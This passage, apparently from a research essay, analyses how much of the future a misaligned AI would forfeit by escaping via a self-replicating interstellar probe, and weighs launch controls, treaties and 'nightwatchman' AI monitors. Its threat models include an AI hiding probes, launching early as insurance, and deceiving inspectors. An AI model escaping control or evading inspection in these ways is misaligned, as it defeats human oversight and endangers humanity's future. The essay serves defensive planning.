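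The main objection to valuing resources proportionally is that it favours extreme gambles. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives in our solar system. They compare a guarantee of this utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. Most people would find it absurd to prefer the gamble, but someone who values resources proportionally has to rank it far higher, because the utopia uses only one star out of about 10²².

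One might instead hold that extra space matters less and less. If each doubling of territory adds the same value, so that g galaxies are worth log₂(1 + g), the reachable universe is worth about 34 doublings. A 90% rogue share forfeits a little over three doublings, or about 10% of the value, and a 10% share forfeits 0.4%. If value has a ceiling and one galaxy is enough to reach half of it, even a 90% share forfeits less than one part in a billion.

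If additional resources have diminishing value, it also matters whether the loss is certain. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. The essay is about countries sharing power after superintelligence, but the same holds for galaxies. If each doubling of resources adds the same value, losing half the galaxies for certain loses 3% of the value, while an even chance of losing everything outside the solar system means an expected loss of about 50%. Someone who values resources in proportion to their quantity would be indifferent between the two.

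The problem with this view is that its ceiling has to apply only to the value our own civilization adds, not to the value of the whole universe. A happy life would then count for less if our descendants already lived elsewhere, but not if aliens did. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that such views can rank an option below another even when it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value.

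The future's value may instead depend on getting several things right at once, such as how people treat digital minds and what they count as a good life. In a simple model from the same essays, the value of the future is the product of five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future then achieves only about 3% of the maximum, and three quarters of futures fall below 3.4%.

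If territory multiplies this product, a civilization headed for about 3% loses 0.3 percentage points to a 10% rogue share and 2.8 points to a 90% share. Improving the other factors by 11% overall would make up for the 10% share, but making up for the 90% share would take a tenfold improvement. If a long period of deliberation would raise one factor from 0.5 to 0.6, skipping it would be well worth it to prevent a 90% rogue share but a mistake to prevent a 10% share.

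The factors in this model are independent, which seems too pessimistic because a civilization's wisdom would probably raise or lower most of them together. If all five always had the same value, the average would be 17%. Moorhouse also warns against imagining a low-scoring future as barren in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. Our own world without its harm and pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

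| How value depends on territory | Loss from a 10% rogue share | Loss from a 90% rogue share |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 10% | 90% |
| Each doubling adds the same amount | 0.4% | 9.7% |
| A ceiling, with one galaxy enough to get halfway | 6 parts in a trillion | 450 parts in a trillion |
| In proportion, but other factors limit the future to 3% of its potential | 0.3% | 2.8% |

Each view's loss is a fraction of the best future possible on that view, so someone unsure which view is right can't simply average the losses. MacAskill and Moorhouse tentatively argue that views without a ceiling on value should count for more in choices between futures that are all better than extinction, because more is at stake on them. Their argument makes the proportional loss a reasonable starting estimate, though it could be wrong.

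### What the lineage does with its share

The table assumes that whatever the lineage does with its galaxies is worth nothing. If it instead achieves a fraction u of what the aligned civilization would have achieved there, a rogue share x costs

x(1 − u)

on the proportional view. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about a quarter of the value lost by building it. With u at 25%, a 10% share costs 7.5% and a 90% share costs 67.5%. Christiano added that more thought could move the guess to zero or to over 90%.

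A future controlled by misaligned AI might still have some value. The forum post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people dismiss such futures largely because they picture an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Real misaligned AIs might instead create conscious beings with rich lives, and might even be more conscious than we are. Christiano argues from the golden rule that if we would want aliens to give a civilization like ours a chance, perhaps we should be willing to do the same for minds unlike us. This argument is strongest for minds that arose much as we did, and it seems weak for an AI whose training left it with an arbitrary goal.

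The main objection, which Christiano also raises, is that a being can deserve kindness without having goals that deserve support. People compare AIs to our children, but could just as well compare them to a corporation that spreads across the universe maximizing profit. Such a lineage might have conscious workers, but Christiano doubts that it would produce much value without trying to. A critic commenting on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* similarly expects that most future beings will not come from economic production. If so, the workers a lineage happened to need would matter little compared with the minds created on purpose.

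MacAskill and Moorhouse's work supports both sides of this dispute. They think the best uses of matter are probably far more valuable than almost all others, so a lineage with different goals would create almost no value by comparison. But an aligned civilization that narrowly missed the best uses would also create very little, in which case the rogue launch would forfeit less than it seems to.

They also doubt the common assumption that humans would agree about values after enough reflection while AIs and aliens would not. They find it more likely that almost nobody would agree, or that many humans, AIs and aliens would. If almost nobody agrees, other people's galaxies may be worth little more to you than the lineage's. If agreement is broad, the lineage might eventually use its galaxies well. Either way, the difference in value between the lineage's galaxies and other people's shrinks.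 This is a decent reason to lower the estimated loss, but the case for broad agreement helps only if the lineage is willing to reconsider its goals. An AI that built its probes to preserve those goals exactly may never reconsider them.

### When the share is worse than empty

The lineage's galaxies could also be worth less than nothing. Something like pain might be an efficient way to control workers, and a lineage that didn't care about them would have no reason to leave it out. Suppose that the lineage spends a fraction b of its resources on things that create suffering, and that suffering counts w times as much as the good the aligned civilization produces with the same resources. The total value is then

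(1 − x) − xbw.

The next table gives the value of b at which the suffering cancels all the good that the aligned civilization does.

| Weight of suffering (w) | 10% rogue share | 90% rogue share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | 11% |
| 10 | 90% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 9% | 0.11% |

MacAskill estimates the weight at between 4 and 10, and expects missed chances to do good to be more common than new sources of suffering. At those weights, a 10% share outweighs the rest only if the lineage creates suffering on purpose or almost everywhere, while a 90% share could outweigh the rest even if the suffering were accidental.

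The main objection is that an advanced AI would probably find better ways to control its machines than pain. Carl Shulman has also pointed out that probes and factories consist mostly of engines, fuel, shielding and industrial equipment, which leaves little room for computation and so for anything that could suffer. That is fairly reassuring about the expansion itself, but less so if the probes' descendants later turn whole galaxies into computers.

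Even if value diminishes with scale, a small lineage could do great harm by creating suffering. On one version of the ceiling view, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the more natural one, good and bad things each have their own ceiling. If a happy civilization around one star gets more than halfway to the ceiling on good, one star's worth of suffering does as much harm as that civilization does good, even if the other 10²² stars are full of happy people. A lineage confined to its first star could cause that much suffering. On this view, almost nothing would be lost if the lineage peacefully took 90% of the galaxies, but more than half of all value would be lost if it held one star and filled it with misery.

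Stopping the suffering might also be impossible. Forethought notes that if defence is much easier than attack, everyone else may be powerless to intervene in a system that creates suffering. The same defensive advantage that let the aligned civilization keep its galaxies would protect the lineage, whatever it did with its own.

### Who would have used those galaxies otherwise

Even without a rogue launch, the aligned civilization might have left many reachable galaxies unused. If it planned to use only half of all reachable galaxies, it could lose 10% of the total and still carry out its whole plan, as long as it didn't mind which galaxies it used. Losing 90% of the total would leave it with a fifth of the number it planned to use.

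MacAskill estimates a chance of around 50% that aliens will eventually settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth does. If they would use it as well as we would, a galaxy we leave empty is worth half as much on average as one we use. A lineage that took such a galaxy and wasted it would destroy that value too, because it would plausibly keep the aliens out. A rogue launch can therefore do enormous damage even if the aligned civilization has decided to stay at home. In this respect, it could be worse than human extinction, which would at least leave the space open to someone else.

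If the aligned civilization would have reached a galaxy first and kept it, aliens would not have got it, so the possibility of aliens does not reduce the loss of that galaxy.

On most views, the loss of a galaxy counts as zero if nobody would ever have used it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse mention environmentalist and suffering-focused perspectives on which the best outcome is to keep most of the accessible cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. On those views, the lineage would ruin the galaxies just by settling them, and an aligned civilization that raced to settle them first might do no better.

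### How much a race would burn

Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) raises the possibility that both sides end up with little, however they divide the territory. Sandberg explains that settlers in Hanson's model move only short distances at a time, so an expansion takes many generations. Settlers claim more territory and leave more descendants if they put more of their resources into reaching the next place first. Over enough generations, this favours those that burn almost everything they find to keep moving.

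Shulman answered this argument in 2012 with an imaginary race between "Eudaimonians", who want to create rich and happy lives, and "Locusts", who want only to expand. The Eudaimonians can behave exactly like Locusts until the last galaxies have been claimed, and then start creating happy lives. Their only handicap is that their probes must also carry instructions for this later stage. Since any probe needs AI, maps and technical knowledge, the extra instructions might take up only a billionth of the stored data and slow the probe by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall about four days behind the Locusts.

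Four days would hardly matter next to the differences in route and braking between any two fleets. The limit on travel also helps, because a small handicap would eventually be decisive if the race never ended. Hanson replied that the strategy works if the patient side holds a large part of the frontier at the start, but that it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human who has it. That seems right, provided the civilization decides what it wants before the probes leave.

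The Eudaimonians still have to match whatever the Locusts burn, so their strategy helps only if the race uses few resources. Sandberg concludes that it does, because the long hops of intergalactic travel involve few generations and little fuel. Even a Lorentz factor of 100 million would use at most about one part in 10¹⁴ of the stars within reach.

Sandberg makes an exception for the lottery at the speed ceiling, where each side gains by launching extra probes. Suppose that two equal sides compete for territory worth V and that each gets a share equal to its share of the spending. A side that spends a against a rival's b is left with

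aV/(a + b) − a.

Each side's best response to the other leads both to spend V/4, so the race burns half of what it is about.

Neither side can burn galaxies it hasn't reached. If all the probes leave from the first few stars, the two sides can burn only those stars, and the waste is trivial. If they advance in hops of 100 million parsecs, they can burn each galaxy they take in order to win the next ones. Only about 6% of the reachable volume lies within one hop of the edge, where no further galaxies remain to be won. Hanson's worry is therefore much stronger for step-by-step expansion than for direct flights. Even then, burning becomes less worthwhile as less remains to be won, and Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to cut back well before the end.

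Rivals who fear losing resources might also use them up early instead of saving them until the universe has cooled, when a given amount of energy can support far more computation. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the details of this argument for waiting are disputed.

### Could the two sides trade?

Both sides could gain from a deal if they wanted different things. An aligned civilization whose values had an upper limit could give up most of the distant galaxies and lose little of what it values. In return, the lineage might agree not to create suffering, to stay away from the Sun's neighbourhood, or to limit the number of probes it launched. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar bargain between humans, in which one group turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and another takes every other galaxy.

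The gains are much smaller if both sides value resources in proportion to their quantity and each has one ideal use for them. Each side then loses every galaxy the other gets, unless some compromise use satisfies both. Similar values don't necessarily help, because a lineage that wanted a slightly mistaken version of happiness might need the same computers that the aligned civilization needs for real happiness. A lineage that cared only about its first star, by contrast, would be much easier to deal with.

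Even a mutually beneficial deal might be impossible to enforce. Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, agrees to run blissful minds for Andy, who lives in the Andromeda galaxy, while Andy runs copies of Earl in exchange. From a distance, Earl could hardly tell a computer running copies of him from one running anything else. If Andy cheats, Earl won't find out for about two million years, and he will keep running the blissful minds in the meantime. Andy's other trading partners would take even longer to find out.

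For two sides that plan to exist for billions of years, though, the delay may not rule out a deal. Two million years is only 0.02% of a ten-billion-year deal, so a patient cheater would gain little compared with what it would lose if the other side stopped its transfers. Between stars 10 light-years apart, news of cheating would arrive in a decade. It is harder to check what the other side is doing and to deal with irreversible actions. If the lineage breaks a promise and claims a galaxy, the aligned civilization can't get it back by withholding future transfers.

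Enforcement would work better if it were local. Forethought proposes that every probe carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that keeps control of the colony the probe founds. It would prevent wasteful races and astronomical suffering, and could also enforce contracts with distant systems. The aligned civilization could put one on each of its own probes, but the escaped probe would have left without one, and its descendants would have to agree to let one in.

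MacAskill thinks countries could one day bind themselves to a treaty by building it into all of their military and police AIs, once each side could inspect the other's AIs and verify their goals. The rogue lineage could in principle accept such a treaty. But its machines would be light-years away, and it could show inspectors one set while hiding another. To rule that out, the aligned civilization would need inspectors with free access to every star system the lineage held, and a lineage safe behind its defences would have little reason to let them in.

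## What the answer implies for priorities

How much attention rogue launches deserve depends on how likely they are as well as on how much they would cost. Since a launch changes the outcome only if humanity keeps Earth, the expected loss is

S × R × L,

where S is the chance that an aligned civilization survives on Earth, R is the chance, if it does, that a rogue probe escapes and founds a lineage, and L is the share of the future's value that the lineage then costs. L depends on the rogue share and on how value grows with territory. Nobody has good estimates of S or R, so the inputs below are assumptions, and figures without a named source are illustrative calculations.

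Suppose there is a 25% chance that an AI tries to take over the world. Suppose also that four out of five such attempts succeed, and that in one in five of the failed attempts the AI has already launched a working probe. The chance of takeover is then 20%, and the chance that humanity wins but a rogue lineage exists is 1%. In the formula, S is 80%, R is 1.25%, and S × R is the same 1%. The table assumes that value is proportional to territory and that the lineage's territory is worth nothing.

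| Illustration | L | Expected loss | Equivalent to losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star lost | 1 part in 10²² | 1 part in 10²⁴ | A hundredth of a star |
| Half lost | 50% | 0.5% | 100 million galaxies |
| Nearly all lost | 95% | 0.95% | 190 million galaxies |

Halving any factor halves the expected loss, but some factors are much more uncertain than others. If the lineage gets only one star, L matters most. Even if a launch were certain, it would forfeit only that star, unless the lineage could do harm out of proportion to its size, for example by creating suffering or triggering vacuum decay.

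If half is lost, R matters most, because L could at most double, while R could be anywhere from almost zero to about 6%, its value if every defeated AI had launched a working probe. If nearly all is lost, R matters even more relative to L, because L can barely increase. A launch is then almost as bad as a takeover, so the comparison between them depends on their probabilities, which are 1% for a launch and 20% for a takeover here.

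Raising S raises the expected loss from rogue launches, because a civilization that is more likely to survive has more to lose. This is no reason to want a lower S, since the quantity to reduce is the combined loss from takeovers and launches.

### Preventing takeover also prevents most launches

The next table shows how three improvements would change that combined loss if each successful launch forfeits half of the future's value and a takeover forfeits all of it.

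| Change | Chance of takeover | Chance that humanity wins but a lineage escapes | Combined expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1% | 20.5% |
| Half as many AIs try to take over | 10% | 0.5% | 10.25% |
| Humanity defeats two attempts in five instead of one | 15% | 2% | 16% |
| Launch controls stop nine probes in ten | 20% | 0.1% | 20.05% |

Alignment work that halves the number of attempts also halves the number of launches, and does about 23 times as much good as the launch controls. Getting better at defeating hostile AIs is also well worth it, but it doubles the number of rogue launches because more AIs lose after sending a probe.

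The assumed share of defeated AIs that have launched a working probe, one in five, is probably too high. A machine that can turn a distant asteroid into a factory can do the same to an asteroid near home. An AI with such a machine could therefore outgrow everyone on Earth within decades and would seldom need to flee. If only one defeated AI in a hundred had launched a working probe, the expected loss in the half-lost illustration would fall from 0.5% to 0.025%, or five million galaxies.

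Two kinds of case remain. In one, people contain or defeat an AI after it has launched a probe. The AI might have gained control of a few factories and then lost them within months, or it might have launched the probe early as insurance. It would need a finished design and enough time to build the probe, and the people who shut the AI down might not know that it had already launched one.

In the other case, a weaker AI has access to space industry. It could never beat the AIs that protect Earth, but it runs mining machines in the asteroid belt, where a radio signal from Earth takes roughly 15 to 30 minutes to arrive. If those machines can already copy themselves, their human designers have solved the hardest problem for it, and it only needs to add an engine. This case seems more worrying to me, because legitimate industry lowers how capable an AI must be to launch a probe.

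That industry doesn't exist yet. *AI takeover using space assets* counts about 15,800 active satellites in May 2026 and concludes that control of satellites alone probably could not give a superintelligent AI lasting power over the world, though it would help with other strategies. In November 2026 the US communications regulator authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million more as an orbital data centre (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). These satellites would put a lot of AI computing in space, but they would not mine anything or build copies of themselves, so they don't bring a rogue launch much closer.

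### Why control should come before a race

A century's wait costs a lone civilization about one part in 50 million of what it could reach. If a rogue lineage is already expanding, the same century could cost nearly everything. Let q be the chance that such a lineage exists and that waiting would let it take 95% of the reachable universe. The expected cost of a century's wait is then about

1/50,000,000 + 0.95q.

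At q = 1%, the possibility of a rival accounts for almost all of the loss from delay, nearly half a million times as much as cosmic expansion does. The two losses are equal only when q is about one in 50 million. The case for hurrying therefore depends almost entirely on q, which people can reduce by controlling launches.

Suppose that a rushed expansion has a 0.1% higher chance of going permanently wrong than one that follows a century of thought. With q at 1%, hurrying is better, because the expected loss from waiting is nearly ten times as large. If launch controls cut q to 0.01%, the expected loss from waiting falls to about a tenth of the loss from hurrying, and it becomes better to take the century than to race.

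A race could also raise q, because it would require people to quickly build large numbers of self-replicating machines, any of which an AI might steal. Everybody else would also lose more by waiting, since a country that sees a rival launch can no longer assume that the galaxies will still be available later.

This argument applies only before a probe escapes, and the controls have to cover everyone. If one government waits while another secretly launches, the careful government may have given up its share for nothing.

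### Earth and the Sun before the stars

Jordan Stone thinks interstellar competition hardly matters compared with what comes before it. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Stone divides the contest into control of Earth, control of the Sun's energy, and control of the galaxy. Stone guesses that the contest on Earth will determine about 70% of the long-term future and the contest for the Sun's energy about 30%, which leaves almost nothing for the race to other stars to determine.

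The argument compares two actors who want to conquer the universe. One sends a craft straight to Alpha Centauri, hoping to build a Dyson swarm there, while the other builds a swarm around the Sun. The second actor has a shorter trip, needs less money to begin, and can soon launch probes to thousands of stars. It can also interfere with the first actor's craft. If that craft relies on lasers near the Sun to slow down, for instance, whoever controls the solar system can block the beam and make the craft fly past its target.

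This is a good argument about where an ambitious actor should begin, but a defeated AI can't choose where to begin. It has already lost the solar system, so it may launch even if the odds are terrible. It also doesn't need a laser or a swarm, because a small, slow probe takes little energy to launch. Stone's conclusion still holds fairly well if the aligned civilization expands soon enough to reach the probe's target star first, but it is much weaker if the civilization leaves the nearby stars empty for a thousand years.

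Commenters on Stone's post mostly doubt the middle stage. One thinks Earth has so much room for growth that a leading power could win outright without going to space. Another objects that nobody could secretly build a swarm from technologies that barely exist, and compares today's efforts to a medieval blacksmith facing a modern factory. Stone sees only about a 20% chance that someone could hide the early work, and even then not for long. Both objections are reasons to give Earth more priority and the Sun less, and neither makes the race to other stars more important.

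Stone still wants people to plan before they spread out, and is about 90% confident that unchecked competition for the galaxy would be a moral catastrophe. But a government strong enough to prevent every unauthorized departure could also last forever. Stone acknowledges that it might let civilization stagnate, and that coordinating all star systems might make a galactic tyranny more likely.

### Making rules before anyone needs them

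William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give space rules more weight. In an essay for the research organization Forethought, MacAskill argues that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could make it permanent by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system, which might multiply its energy supply a billionfold. He also lists the governance of deep space among the most valuable areas for new work in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*

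MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a treaty could allow missions beyond the solar system only with a high degree of international consensus. They think agreements to limit power grabs are generally easier to reach early, when people can't yet tell who would win and so have little reason to oppose limits on the winner. Because hardly anyone works on interstellar rules today, such a treaty may also face little opposition.

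A treaty imposing a long delay has three main problems. First, superintelligent AI could overturn everything before the treaty matters. Second, governments may never agree to it, because companies want profits from space and countries fear that their adversaries will dominate it, as 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* points out. 80,000 Hours therefore finds it more promising to settle in advance how to divide property and restrict weapons. Third, a misaligned AI will not obey a treaty, however many countries sign it.

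A treaty can make a rogue launch harder even if the people planning the launch ignore it. It can set rules for everyone else on what to inspect, what not to build and whom to alert. A law against selling plutonium works in much the same way, by restricting the sellers a criminal would need.

Launches from Earth might be easy to police for a while. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), a podcast episode with the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson, discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The United States could then inspect nearly everything launched from Earth. But the episode also considers whether it might use its lead to keep rivals out of space, and how they might respond with hacking or strikes on launch sites. Inspecting launches from Earth would also no longer be enough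 once factories in space could build probes from asteroids.

The million-satellite approval shows how far practice is from international consent, since one national regulator made a decision that will change the night sky for everyone. The European Southern Observatory, which runs large telescopes in Chile, responded by calling for international mechanisms to assess such projects (Gough 2026, *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers*). If governments can't agree on how to approve satellites, agreement on interstellar probes may be harder than MacAskill and Moorhouse hope, though far less money is currently at stake in probes.

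### A plan that leaves the stars until after alignment

*AI 2040*, released by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow its arrival until the world is ready.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) proposes that both countries first move their AI chips into data centres that the other side can inspect, and hold AI at about the level of the best human experts while billions of copies work on alignment. They would build superintelligence only once they could trust it, and would then consult it about settling the galaxies. If the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, the plan would allow it. Waiting those 60 extra years would forfeit about one part in 80 million of the reachable universe, provided that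 nothing had escaped.

For preventing rogue launches, the inspections on Earth matter more than the plans for space. Inspectors would watch the special zones where AI runs heavy industry, which is where an AI would most likely build a probe. The weak point is the 1.5% of chips that the group expects a cheating government could hide. It calculates that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But an AI in such a project might settle for escaping, which could take less ability than winning.

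A separate supplement covers how to divide space. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the supplement's central idea is to give people claims on distant resources and let them sell those claims later. The supplement also suggests releasing resources gradually, with 10% released now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on.

According to the critique, the rich would buy up the claims and keep them forever, much as a few people gained control of Russian state companies after ordinary citizens sold their privatization vouchers cheaply. The critique proposes banning sales. Another worry came up in the comments on the *AI 2040* announcement. A believer could ask an AI to keep them faithful to one doctrine, and others might copy this to prove their loyalty, until the values in large parts of space could no longer change. The supplement's rules against slavery and torture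 wouldn't prevent that.

Both objections concern fairness and freedom among people whose AIs obey them. A commenter on *On owning galaxies* remarks that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned. A rogue launch falls between those cases, because the claims would hold only for whatever the lineage hadn't taken.

Releasing resources gradually could make this worse. After a thousand years, 70% of them would still be unowned, and if they were also unoccupied, a rogue lineage could take them. The remedy is to separate occupation from ownership, so that caretaker probes could hold the galaxies while people took as long as they liked to decide who should own them.

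### A monitor on every probe

Forethought's August 2026 proposal to put a nightwatchman on every probe comes from a passing remark in the same supplement. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* makes a related proposal and notes that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering something very similar in 2022.

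To keep control of its colony, the nightwatchman would check how people used large computers and factories, and would let a new probe leave only if it carried a copy of the nightwatchman. Its rules would also forbid stealing other people's territory and trying to destroy the universe. Legitimate authorities could update these rules by radio.

Forethought raises several objections. Launching the nightwatchmen would lock in a set of rules, and mistakes in them might last. Strict rules could prevent moral progress, but if they were easy to change, someone could make them worse. The surveillance would also have to be extensive. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only their narrow code. It suggests the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted out of contact, but Sandberg estimates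 that this is about 100 billion years away.

Identical nightwatchmen would also share their faults. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all of them lose their protection together. If ten independent designs each guard a tenth of the colonies, all ten will almost certainly not fail, but there is a nearly 10% chance that at least one will. Variety is therefore safer against harms that stay local, but more dangerous if a single unguarded colony could trigger vacuum decay. Putting two independent designs on every probe, with either able to stop a forbidden act, would cut the chance of both failing to 1 in 10,000, though it would also make it more likely that a faulty guard blocks something harmless.

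Parrack long opposed this kind of governance for fear of lock-in and tyranny, but has moved towards accepting it. Parrack now thinks that preventing catastrophe matters more than it once seemed, even if defence is easier than attack, and that people might set definitions of "catastrophe" and "tyranny" that later generations could still amend. This is a reasonable hope, but nobody has shown how to allow good amendments while preventing bad ones.

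None of this would constrain a probe that had already escaped, but nightwatchmen could stop the aligned civilization's own colonies from launching more rogue probes, which matters if there will be billions of them. They could also watch for intruders in any system they reached first.

But Forethought also suggests holding back all probes until people have settled the rules, and perhaps until technology has nearly stopped improving. Waiting is sensible unless a rogue probe has escaped, in which case it could be disastrous. A simple guard for the nearest stars should therefore be ready well before the full rules are.

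### What would change the priority

The size of the smallest workable replicator may matter most. If it weighs 30 grams, as Armstrong and Sandberg suggest, an AI with one laboratory might be able to launch it. If it needs about ten million tonnes of machines and fuel, as in Barlow's estimate, only an AI that already controls a large space industry could launch it, and there would be little risk of a rogue launch separate from the risk of takeover.

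How fast industry can grow in space also matters, and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, calls for harder thinking about what is needed to build a Dyson sphere. Stone expects a full swarm to take 20 to 60 years, but calls this a subjective opinion. A commenter replies that a billion-kilogram colony that doubled every month could take Mercury apart in about four years. Fast growth lets the aligned civilization respond sooner, but it also shortens the lineage's build time and makes it easier for an AI to assemble a launcher before anyone notices.

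Several other findings would raise the priority:

- A small probe can reach nearly the speed ceiling without a conspicuous launch, so that hiding no longer means travelling slowly.
- A lineage with one star could trigger vacuum decay or some other disaster that spreads.
- The aligned civilization is likely to wait for centuries before it occupies even the nearest stars.

Preventing rogue launches would be a lower priority if telescopes could reliably spot small launches, or if a civilization with a Dyson swarm could destroy a young colony from home. Better measurements of dark energy would change our estimate of how much of the universe is reachable, but a takeover and a rogue launch put the same region at risk, so their relative importance would stay about the same.

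### What people can do before such probes exist

On these numbers, most of the effort should go to preventing AI takeover, which would be worth doing even if interstellar travel proved impossible. A little work specifically on launches still looks worthwhile, mainly because so few people do it and some of it takes few resources.

Keeping space industry dependent on Earth is probably the best single measure. A mining fleet that has to import its computer chips can't keep reproducing at another star, however clever the AI that steals it is. Governments could require a licence for any machine that can make all of its own parts, and inspect such machines far more strictly than ordinary mining equipment. Stone similarly recommends caution about self-replicating machines and asteroid mining, since today's rules for them may shape the rules for much larger industries later. The restriction would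 slow growth in space, and companies would press to remove it as soon as it began to hold them back.

Governments would give up little by agreeing now to a treaty clause on missions beyond the solar system, because nobody is ready to launch a self-replicating probe. They could also add space equipment to their plans for AI emergencies, as *AI takeover using space assets* recommends. After any serious incident, investigators should search for launches as well as surviving copies of the AI, and preserve its records.

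Researchers can also study how to detect a small probe and what a guard would need to do at another star. *Interstellar conquests*, the post that described the race for Wolf 359, argues that the prospects are much worse in races to conquer new systems than in guarding settled ones, and that defending against such a race probably takes an overwhelming advantage. That favours designing the guards early, though building them early is riskier because a rogue AI would want to steal a finished self-replicating guard.
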